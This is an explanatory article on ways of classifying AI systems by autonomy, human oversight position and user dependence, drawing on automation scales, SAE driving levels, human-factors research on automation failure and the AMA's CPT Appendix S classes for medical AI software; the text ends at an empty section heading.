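# Classifying AI systems by autonomy, assistance and user dependence, and the risks of each class

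## What does it mean to class an AI system by autonomy, assistance or dependence?

Engineers, regulators and medical bodies classify AI systems in several ways. The most common is by how much a system does without a person, from software that only offers suggestions to software that acts and reports afterwards. Another is by how wide a range of tasks the system covers. Most of the older schemes leave out a newer concern, which is how far a system leads people to depend on it. Classification matters because products built on the same underlying technology can have very different risks.

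A company could sell the same language model, the software behind chatbots, in four forms. As a grammar checker, it underlines mistakes in a letter and proposes corrections. As an adviser, it answers questions about pensions or back pain. As an agent, it books a flight and pays with the customer's card. As a companion, it chats every evening, keeps a record of the user's day and replies with affection. A bad correction may leave a clumsy sentence in the letter. Bad advice may do a lot of damage, but only if someone follows it. The agent can spend money on the wrong flight before anybody checks. A lonely user may find it hard to stop using the companion, or may stop seeing friends, even if it never gives a false answer or touches a bank account.

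Testing the model alone would reveal little of this. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper on how companies test AI products, gives unauthorized transactions as an example of a risk that a product can add and that the evaluation of its model never measured. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on 1,331 AI incidents involving children, argues that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm when a company offers it to vulnerable users as a companion app. A collection of incidents cannot give the rate of such harm, but it is enough to show that a product built on a well-tested model can be unsafe. The class can also differ between tasks within a single product. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, describes a customer-support assistant that may draft the explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without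 a separate check.

In practice, a seller would adjust the model for each form through instructions or further training, so the four products would rarely contain exactly the same model. Holding the model fixed just makes it easier to see how much the form contributes.

### Autonomy, capability, agency and generality

Writers on AI use the terms for these differences loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition even of "agent". In defining the term, OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a broader definition that works well enough: an AI agent is software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as fetching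 a web page or clicking a button.

Four properties of AI systems need separate names. *Autonomy* is the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. *Capability* is how well it can perform tasks, regardless of what its makers permit it to do. *Agency* is the capacity to form and carry out intended actions, which in an AI system depends largely on its tools and access. Feng and colleagues mean only an impetus for action here, and set aside whether software can have intentions in the full sense. *Generality* is the range of tasks a system can perform.

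Autonomy and agency are the terms people most often confuse. Feng and colleagues distinguish them with two imaginary agents. The first has only a calculator, so it can do very little and has low agency, but it has high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing many calculations without supervision. The second has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user what to do next, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

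Autonomy is also distinct from capability, because an agent's developer chooses how often it must consult someone. Feng and colleagues imagine using the same model, with the same tools and computer, to produce a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In one version, the user plans the work and does the reading, while the software suggests search queries and completes lines of code. In another, the software plans, reads, analyses data and writes the report alone, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. The model is equally capable in both. They grade the arrangements between these extremes by the role left to the user.

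Generality also varies separately from autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rated four systems on scales from 0 to 5. Waymo's driverless car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, since it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot that could only converse, got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, got 1 for generality. These scores are two researchers' judgments about systems that are now old, but it would be hard to argue that ChatGPT-3.5 was more autonomous than Waymo's car or less general.

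Researchers define autonomy differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it as a capacity to act without external direction or control, while Feng and colleagues treat it as a matter of design. If a company removes an approval step from its AI travel agent, the agent becomes more autonomous under the design definition, whereas the capacity definition, read literally, implies that it already had that autonomy. The design definition is more practical for most purposes because a company can change the setting and an outsider can check it. Oddly, though, an agent that constantly consults a second agent rates as less autonomous under this definition even if no person is watching either of them, because Feng and colleagues count other AI agents as possible users.

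Some research does not need these distinctions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, which is reasonable because its experiments vary autonomy and hold the other components of agency constant. The distinctions are necessary for comparing real products, which vary in all these components at once.

### In, on and out of the loop

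Another set of terms describes a person's role in the system's actions. A person is *in the loop* if the system needs their approval for each action. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself but they can step in to stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if they have no part in the action.

These terms have long been used in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied them to robots that select targets and fire. It counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the human's supervision was so limited. The report cites the robotics writer Peter W. Singer on the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. He says that the operator has half a second to override the machine, and that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be its better judgment.

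*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, based on what the person causes. If no decision is made unless the person acts, the person is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead without the person, who could still have blocked or altered it, the person is on the loop. In the paper's example, a self-driving car waits for the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react (effectively out of the loop, although the driver may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand). The same driver occupies all three positions on one journey. A loop position therefore belongs to a particular decision, so a seller who describes a whole product as "human in the loop" leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know.

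The position does not guarantee *oversight* either, meaning the ways people approve, watch, correct or stop a system. Someone who clicks "approve" on every payment without reading it is still in the loop, because no payment goes through without their approval. Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if they have been prepared for the job and can intervene, and they argue that such a person on the loop may give better protection than an inattentive one in it. With AI agents, the job often falls to the customer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents ask their users for approval as they work, which blurs the line between user and overseer. For example, a traveller who wants a flight also becomes responsible for checking the software that books it.

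### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

*Reliance* is using or accepting what a system provides. *Over-reliance* is doing so when the user's own judgment or another source would serve better. *Dependence* is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's judgment. It may be instrumental (for getting tasks done) or emotional.

For tasks with a right answer, researchers have a fairly clear threshold for over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong output. Comfort can't be wrong in that way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term emotional overreliance for emotional dependence in the sense just given. It identifies this pattern by qualities of the reliance, such as difficulty disengaging or habitually handing important judgments to the system. It sets no threshold of intensity, because someone would then have to say how much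 emotional support from an AI is too much. The paper also distinguishes the pattern from any harm that results from relying on the system, and either can occur without the other.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) draws a similar distinction using addiction research. In the paper, reliance concerns whether a person accepts or rejects an output on a given task, while problematic use concerns whether they can regulate their engagement at all. Heavy use alone does not show that use is problematic, since someone may choose to spend hours a day with a chatbot and remain in control.

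### What a classification is for

People classify AI systems to help them make decisions about design, responsibility and oversight. A developer has to decide how often the travel agent should stop for approval. After an accident, responsibility is harder to assign if people made few of the decisions. Human Rights Watch feared that it would arguably be unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable for the actions of a weapon that picks its own targets. The amount of oversight a system needs also depends on its autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for tightly restricted systems and continuous monitoring, with a way to override, for highly autonomous ones.

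Lawmakers must specify which systems a law covers. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) traces nearly all legal definitions of AI to four families. One, which began at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, emphasizes capability and autonomy. Another, from a US bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, sets its scope by a system's effect on decisions. A law that follows the bill's approach might not cover a companion app that makes no decisions about anyone.

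A classification is useful here if knowing a system's class tells you something new about its risk. Autonomy alone does this only in part. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) compares AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, with an AI system for missile defence. Both rate high on autonomy, although AlphaGo Zero can do almost no harm. A separate rating for impact distinguishes them, but "high impact" nearly restates the risk, and most people already know that missile defence systems can do serious harm. The rating may still help an office that keeps an inventory of hundreds of systems.

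People must also be able to tell which class a system belongs to. In Aiken's survey, more than 360 people, each randomly assigned one of four frameworks, made over 1,800 classifications of real systems from short descriptions. The OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems* explains that a result counted as consistent if at least 65 per cent of respondents gave the same answer and it matched an expert's. Respondents classified impact consistently but struggled with autonomy. They did better when the levels of autonomy were named "perception", "decision" and "action" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". The survey dates from late 2020, before the current agents existed, so it is poor evidence of how well people would classify them, though labels that describe what a system does probably still work better.

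Classifying systems by who makes the decision does better on the test. According to *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), the typical risks are misinterpretation and over-reliance where people decide and the AI informs them, and incorrect actions, bias and misalignment (the pursuit of aims that nobody intended) where the AI makes the routine decisions and people handle exceptions. An inspector who knew only which arrangement a hospital or bank had chosen would therefore know which risks to check first. Terminology is inconsistent, however. The paper calls the AI-driven arrangement "human-in-the-loop", although by Baum and Laux's test the people in it are mostly on the loop. The distinction can also mislead in borderline cases. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent able to earn revenue alone and an agent that needs one simple approval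 to do so fall into different classes but carry similar risks.

None of this covers AI companions. An inspector can largely determine a system's autonomy by examining how its makers set it up, but dependence also depends on the particular user. One person may talk to a companion for amusement while another treats the same companion as their only confidant. People can also become dependent on products that nobody sold as companions, since some users deliberately steer general-purpose assistants into a relationship, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

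Dependence need not rise or fall with autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and returned immediately for the next one, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The users appear to have sent the messages themselves, so they were in the loop for each one. Severe cases of the kinds the study tracked occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

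Evidence from Suh and colleagues also suggests that dependence lies in the relation between user and system. They asked 114 adults in 2024 why they used AI, and a year later asked them about problematic use. The motives predicted the later problems. Turning to AI to manage feelings explained more of that link than frequency of use did, even when the original motive was practical. The answers are self-reports, and ordinary users may differ from this group, because 69 of the participants had earlier spent five weeks in an experiment that had them talk to an AI daily about social and emotional matters.

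The calculator agent is the reverse case, since it runs all night with no user present to become attached to it. Autonomy and dependence can also occur together. A highly autonomous assistant that managed someone's whole correspondence could well foster instrumental dependence. Requiring approval before each message is the obvious remedy for too much autonomy, but it would not help a user who cannot stop asking for messages.

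## What did earlier scales of automation show?

Engineers were grading automation decades before AI agents existed, and today's scales for agents descend from that work, as Liu, Saxena and Asthana note in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). It began with undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank examined how an operator could control a vehicle's mechanical arms and sensors from a distance, and set out ten ways of dividing the work between the operator and a computer. The version that most people know is a restatement from 2000, which runs roughly like this:

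| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one |
| 4 | Suggests a single option | Follows it or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless someone objects | Can veto the action |
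| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program calls for it | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts | Has no part |

At level 5 the person is in the loop, and at level 6 the person is on the loop. From level 7 upwards the person has no control over the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the person finds out about it. The scale therefore measures control over the decision at its lower levels and information about the decision at its upper levels.

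Sheridan and Verplank wrote that fully autonomous undersea robots were not available, and that the most reliable course was to add a modest amount of computer help while people kept the higher-level planning and decisions. They did not recommend moving up their ten levels of automation, though they expected computers to take over more of the work in the long run.

### Four stages instead of one

The ten levels mainly grade how far the choice of an action is automated. Before choosing, an operator has to notice what is happening and understand it, and software can help with that too. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

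Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same height, and an air traffic controller has to keep them apart. Software that gathers information could highlight the two aircraft on a crowded radar screen. Software that analyses it could project their paths and warn that they will pass too close in four minutes. At the decision stage, a program could recommend turning one aircraft twenty degrees to the left. At the action stage, it could send that instruction to the cockpit without the controller speaking.

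Each function can have its own level. The decision software might list five possible turns, recommend one, or pick one and carry it out unless the controller objects. A control centre could fully automate the highlighting and the warnings and still leave every decision to the controller. This arrangement is common wherever mistakes have serious consequences, but it is hard to describe on the single scale.

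With the extra detail, some systems no longer have a clear order. One centre might have fully automatic warnings and no help with decisions, while another has only crude warnings but software that recommends turns. To say which is more automated, we would have to decide how much a step at one stage counts compared with a step at another, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Neither scheme covers how predictable the software is. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, add a second axis for this called technical autonomy, which is the freedom a machine has in how it carries out its task. They compare two self-driving cars that need no human help. One always gives the same output for the same input, while the other learns from experience and exchanges data with other machines. The two cars are equally autonomous in the design sense, because neither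 involves its user, but an investigator would find a crash by the second car much harder to explain.

### The driving levels

The best-known descendant of these scales is J3016, a standard for driving automation from SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5 according to who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when the system cannot handle a situation, and in which conditions the system may operate. The standard calls these conditions, which include road type, speed, weather and area, the operational design domain.

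| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Driver, on request | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
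| 5: full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The standard grades only sustained driving, so a car at level 0 may still brake by itself in an emergency. It assigns levels to features rather than to whole cars, so the same car might run at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in town.

The standard measures a feature's autonomy, not its capability, so the level depends on what the manufacturer intends the feature to do. A level 2 system that drives a thousand miles without a mistake is still level 2, and its driver still has to watch the road.

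Level 2 and level 3 place very different duties on the driver, although they may look identical to a passenger because the car steers, accelerates and brakes in both. At level 2, the driver has to notice whatever the system misses, such as a stopped lorry, and act without any prompting. At level 3, the driver may look away and read email but must take over when the car signals. The car, rather than the driver, therefore has to detect when it is approaching its limits, early enough for a distracted person to respond.

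A 2014 review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, supports drawing a line somewhere around here. Someone using adaptive cruise control, which only manages speed and distance, still has to attend to the road, whereas the driver of a highly automated car can turn to other tasks. Drivers who did so lost track of the traffic around them, compared with people driving manually. (Drivers with cruise control also lost track if they took up other tasks, but they had less opportunity to.)

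Taking over is hard because the driver has to put down the phone, look up, find the other vehicles and judge their speeds, work out why the car has asked for help, and then choose what to do. A driver's hands may be on the wheel long before the driver understands the situation. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes a simulator experiment in which 26 drivers took from about 2 to about 26 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. People would presumably hurry in an emergency, but hurrying does not help them understand the situation. A United Nations regulation for level 3 lane-keeping systems normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels nearly 280 metres in ten seconds.

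Keeping the driver on watch at level 2 avoids the handover, but watching a system that hardly ever fails is dull. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), Vasta and Biondi describe earlier studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more often once the automation was on, but they call the overall findings mixed. A driver who looks away at level 2 is treating the car as if it were at level 3, even though a level 2 car may never prompt the driver to take over.

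### What happens when automation fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why this was likely in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

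Operators also get worse at taking over, since skills fade without practice. An operator who steps in suddenly lacks a manual operator's knowledge of what the plant has been doing for the past hour. Bainbridge observed that some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. She added that early automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by doing it, which the next generation would not have done. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators will get almost no practice at work.

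Bainbridge had a strong argument but few measurements. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it covered a later stage, such as deciding instead of analysing, or had a higher level within a stage. They tested whether more automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed, a pattern Wickens calls the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

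The experiments measured such different things that the team compared only rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and again by the result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this means taking every possible pair of versions and computing

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs.

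A tau of +1 means that performance was always better with more automation, −1 that it was always worse, and 0 that there was no tendency either way.

While the automation worked, tau averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, tau averaged −0.34 across nine. More automation also tended to reduce people's self-reported workload (−0.24) and their situation awareness, or grasp of what the system was doing (−0.29). These last two results are weak. The workload result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the awareness result barely met it. Awareness fell in five experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two.

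The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This is probably because people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation as they do so. In the air traffic example, a controller who picks every turn will know where the aircraft are when the software crashes, but one who has only been approving turns may not. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had worked on both. The −0.90 is therefore not a reliable estimate, but it is a good reason to test the idea further.

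Tau also measures only how consistently performance fell, not how far. A small but statistically significant drop counts as much as a collapse. An engineer could therefore conclude from these results that a trade-off probably exists, but not whether the routine gains outweigh the occasional disaster, which depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm each failure does.

The meta-analysis found no safe medium level of automation, a popular compromise meant to give people some help while keeping them involved. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk. One of the 18 experiments, reported in Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, suggests that sharing a task can be worse than dividing it. When people and software came up with options jointly, they did significantly worse than when either did so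 alone. Handing the selection of an option to the software lowered workload, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but also raised awareness, which contradicts it.

### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. This matters because students lack a nuclear operator's years of training. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the crews handled failures no worse as it increased. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

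Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve stuck, but the automation, a system that guided crews through test procedures, never failed. Working software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so good performance there is little evidence of how crews would perform if the software broke down. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could easily have missed a real difference.

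They also doubted the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings of how far automation had put them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), addressed each criticism and kept the sceptical conclusion.

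The point about the valve seems to rule out reading the simulator study as a refutation. But evidence about professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. Accident records offer some support for the trade-off. In 2019, Valerie Gawron documented 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and 58 per cent involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation. But these cases were selected because automation played a part, so they cannot show how often it causes trouble or how many accidents it prevents.

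Later work suggests that the outcome depends on which part fails. In a simulated air traffic task, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested people who had both a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one. The results suggest that the simple aid can help people catch the advanced one's failures, as long as the simple aid keeps working. When both failed, people detected the failure less well, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlighting to know where to look. Adding a basic warning system to a highly automated one is therefore useful mainly if the two are unlikely to fail together.

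### Judging the safety of level 4 cars

A car with nobody in the driver's seat has no takeover problem of this kind. Waymo's driverless taxis operate at level 4, which means the car only has to drive in certain areas and conditions, but must get itself to safety when it cannot continue driving. A company that runs such cars can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers.

A large difference in crash rates over hundreds of millions of miles is very unlikely to be luck, but its size depends on the company's estimate of how often people would have crashed on similar roads. Outsiders can check that estimate only if they can see how the company matched the roads and allowed for crashes that human drivers never report. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only three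 or four in 300 million miles, too few for a comparison to mean much.

A good average also gives limited reassurance about unusual situations, because all the cars in a fleet run the same software and may handle such a situation badly in the same way. If several cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction without hurting anyone, and a regulator then barred the whole fleet from freeways, a count of injury crashes would include neither the errors nor the ban.

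Such a ban would leave the cars at level 4 and only narrow the conditions in which they could operate. For a regulator, those conditions may be more informative than the level, since a slow shuttle in a car park and a taxi that crosses a city at night can both be at level 4. A maker of level 2 or level 3 cars cannot use a driverless fleet's safety record as evidence that its own cars are safe, because they still depend on a driver who may not be paying attention.

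### Is full automation the goal?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objected in 2020 that scales like Sheridan and Verplank's imply that designers should aim for full automation, and that the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. He proposed grading human control and computer automation separately, each from low to high. A piano has high human control and little automation, and an airbag has the reverse. A digital camera has a lot of both, because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject, frames it and decides when to press the button. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for this combination, although he accepts that an airbag has to act on its own.

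The complaint about ladders applies more to how people have read the scales than to what their creators intended. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. SAE says its levels are descriptive and imply no particular order in which products should reach the market. The four-stage model is closer still to Shneiderman's view, since it allows software to do all the gathering and analysis while a person makes every decision.

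Whether control is zero-sum depends on what the person controls. For a single decision it generally is, because the aircraft either turns without the controller's approval or does not. The camera avoids this trade-off because the photographer gives up control over the exposure and gains control over the picture. The photographer can also see a bad picture at once and take another, whereas a driver who discovers a mistake at 100 kilometres an hour cannot try again. High control and high automation are therefore much easier to combine where mistakes are visible and reversible.

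In the meta-analysis, more automation generally left people worse prepared for a breakdown. But the experiments varied the degree of automation without testing designs that also set out to give people more control, so this trade-off is not clear evidence against Shneiderman. Jamieson and Skraaning raised a related doubt in a 2018 exchange with David Kaber, who had helped develop the levels. Both sides agreed that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. If so, two control rooms at the same level could have very different safety records, depending on factors such as their displays and crew training.

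## How does medicine separate assistive, augmentative and autonomous AI?

The main scale of automation in American medicine is for billing, whereas engineers drew up theirs to help them design control systems. Doctors report their services to insurers using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of more than 11,000 codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. CPT's Appendix S sorts AI software into three classes. Assistive software draws a doctor's attention to relevant data, augmentative software derives a new measure from the data, and autonomous software reaches its own conclusion.

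The panel that decides on codes adopted the appendix in September 2021 and accepted a revision in May 2026. According to the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026), the revision takes effect in January 2027, so the older wording applies until then.

### Why a billing label matters

CPT codes traditionally describe a physician's work. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) write in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* that the value of that work depends on the time, skill, physical effort and judgment it takes, and on the stress of possibly harming the patient. They helped create the classification, and some worked for companies with a stake in it, including an insurer and the maker of an eye-screening program.

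The labels assistive, augmentative and autonomous describe how the work is divided between the software and the physician. Software can take over part of the physician's work, but it can also add to it, because a complicated result takes time to interpret. A physician using assistive software still has to interpret the data and write a report, so there is work to pay for, while autonomous software may leave the physician with no work to bill.

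A chatbot-written account on the Bruce Document Blog (2026) describes how Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, priced autonomous eye screening when the service got its own billing code, 92229. Medicare gave the code a value of zero for physician work. It found that its usual method, which adds up staff time and equipment, missed the main cost, the software. Medicare left the price to its regional contractors in 2021, then set a national price of about $46 in 2022 by borrowing the value of another eye-care code.

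A code does not guarantee payment. Most AI services receive Category III codes, which are temporary and mainly help researchers and insurers collect data on new technology. According to the AMA's *CPT® Category III Codes* (2026), these codes have no standard values, and each insurer decides whether to pay. They generally expire after five years unless the panel extends them or converts them into permanent Category I codes, which require published evidence that the service works.

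### How to classify a piece of software

The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* gives definitions rather than a flow chart, but the definitions imply three tests in a natural order.

1. *Does the software derive a new parameter?* A parameter is a number or category, such as a score, an index or a classification. It must differ in kind from the input, and adding, averaging or measuring the input is not enough. Software that derives no parameter and draws no conclusion is assistive.
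2. *Is the parameter clinically meaningful?* The developer needs documents showing that it contributes to the care of patients. If doctors already use an equivalent measure, the developer should show that the two agree. If the measure is new, the developer should show that it affects how doctors manage patients. A parameter that fails this test presumably earns neither of the two higher labels.
3. *Does the software reach its own interpretation?* If it stops at the parameter, it is augmentative. If it goes on to a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, without a physician taking part at the time, it is autonomous.

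A table that the AMA issued with the revision adds who has to interpret the result and gives examples from the code set:

| Class | Output | Proof of clinical meaning | Physician must interpret and report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data | Unnecessary | Yes | Assessment of the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram (0764T, 0765T) |
| Augmentative | A new parameter | Necessary | Sometimes | Estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries (75580) |
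| Autonomous | A parameter and a conclusion | Necessary | No | Retinal imaging (92229) |

The word "sometimes" is new; the older version always required a physician to interpret augmentative output. The AMA now notes that existing codes typically cover this interpretation, for example when a surgeon uses the number to plan an operation. A developer whose software is classed as augmentative therefore cannot assume that doctors will be paid separately for reading its output.

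### Three services, step by step

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Medtronic's GI Genius, described in Healio's *Q&A* (2021), highlights suspected polyps on the video as the camera moves. A highlighted spot is not a score or an index, and the doctor still decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software therefore fails the first test and is assistive.

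Polyp highlighting appears to have no billing code of its own. The closest match is computer-aided detection in breast imaging, which Frank and colleagues gave as an example of assistive software in 2022. The mammogram codes cover the examination whether or not the doctor uses such software, so doctors receive no extra fee for using it.

NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2024), from the body that evaluates treatments for the English health service, describes software that helps to characterize polyps as well as detect them, by features such as size and tissue type. Software that labels a polyp as probably precancerous or probably harmless has derived a category, and that output would be augmentative if the developer could show that it contributes to care. The same device would then have outputs in two classes, much as one car can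 have features at two driving levels.

**A derived cardiac measure.** Fractional flow reserve (FFR) indicates how much a narrowed artery restricts the blood supply to the heart. It is a ratio of two pressures when blood flow is at its maximum:

FFR = pressure beyond the narrowing / pressure before the narrowing.

If the pressure is 100 before the narrowing and 70 beyond it, the FFR is 0.70, so the artery can carry roughly 70 per cent of its normal maximum flow. Doctors commonly treat 0.80 or less as a sign that the narrowing matters. They traditionally measure FFR by threading a wire with a pressure sensor into the artery, but software can now estimate it from a CT scan.

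The estimate passes the first test because the input is a set of images and the output is a ratio of pressures. It passes the second because cardiologists already use FFR, and the developer can compare the estimates with readings from the wire. But the software does not decide whether the patient needs a stent, so it is augmentative. Its code, 75580, includes that word and requires a physician's interpretation and report, although the revised definition no longer requires them for every augmentative service.

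Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. *Close the care gap* (2025), a brochure from Digital Diagnostics, explains how the company's autonomous AI program, LumineticsCore, screens for this damage. A trained operator at an ordinary clinic takes two photographs of each eye, and the software makes the diagnosis. Patients with no more than mild disease come back in a year, and the others see a specialist.

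The software classifies each case as more than mild disease or not, that category determines who needs a specialist, and no physician interprets the photographs. It passes all three tests, so it is autonomous, and its code is 92229. According to AAPC, an association of medical coders, code 92227 covers the same kind of photograph when clinical staff review it remotely, and 92228 covers it when a physician interprets it remotely.

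The description of 92229 originally said "automated", but the panel changed this to "autonomous" in February 2022. Frank and colleagues argue that "automated" suggests only an efficient workflow. For instance, a hospital might automatically run a three-dimensional measurement on every chest scan, although only some patients need it.

### The three levels of autonomous software

The AMA further divides autonomous software into three levels by what happens after it reaches a conclusion. At *Level I*, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician accepts or rejects it. At *Level II*, the software can act only after a physician has had a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for example in response to an alert. At *Level III*, the software starts the treatment itself and continues unless a physician intervenes.

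Insulin dosing, one of the fields in which the AMA reports having AI codes, illustrates how the levels differ. A Level I program would recommend a higher dose and wait for the doctor. A Level II program would announce the higher dose and deliver it an hour later unless the doctor cancelled. A Level III program might adjust the dose every few minutes, too often for anyone to check each change, so the doctor would look at a week of blood sugar readings to see whether the treatment was working. The AMA expects this kind of oversight at Level III, typically over many interventions.

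Under Baum and Laux's test, the physician is in the loop at Level I and on the loop at Level II. At Level III, the physician is on the loop for the treatment as a whole but out of the loop for the first dose.

The AMA puts the eye-screening code at Level I, a modest kind of autonomy. The software diagnoses alone but does nothing to the patient. The revision specifies that "automatically" refers only to how the algorithm gets from input to output. Software that suggests one course of action and leaves the choice to a person would be around level 4 of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The physician's power to reject the recommendation may be of limited use. A family doctor can decline to refer a patient to a specialist, but may lack the training to tell from the photographs whether the diagnosis is wrong.

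The line between Levels II and III has attracted criticism. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), a consultant's blog post in which two chatbots review the revision, considers software that gives a 30-second alert and then acts. The post calls the case undecidable because at both levels the software acts unless somebody stops it. But the AMA's wording seems to settle it, since only Level II requires a chance to stop the action before it begins. It is harder to decide whether 30 seconds is a "reasonable opportunity", since that might be enough for a doctor at the bedside but not for one who is asleep.

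A better objection in the same post concerns a simple device that changes a patient's treatment whenever a raw sensor reading crosses a threshold. The device seems assistive because it derives no new parameter, yet it acts on the patient without anyone's approval. It would have no obvious class, because the scheme is based on the assumption that software that acts has also derived something and interpreted it.

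### What four years of use revealed

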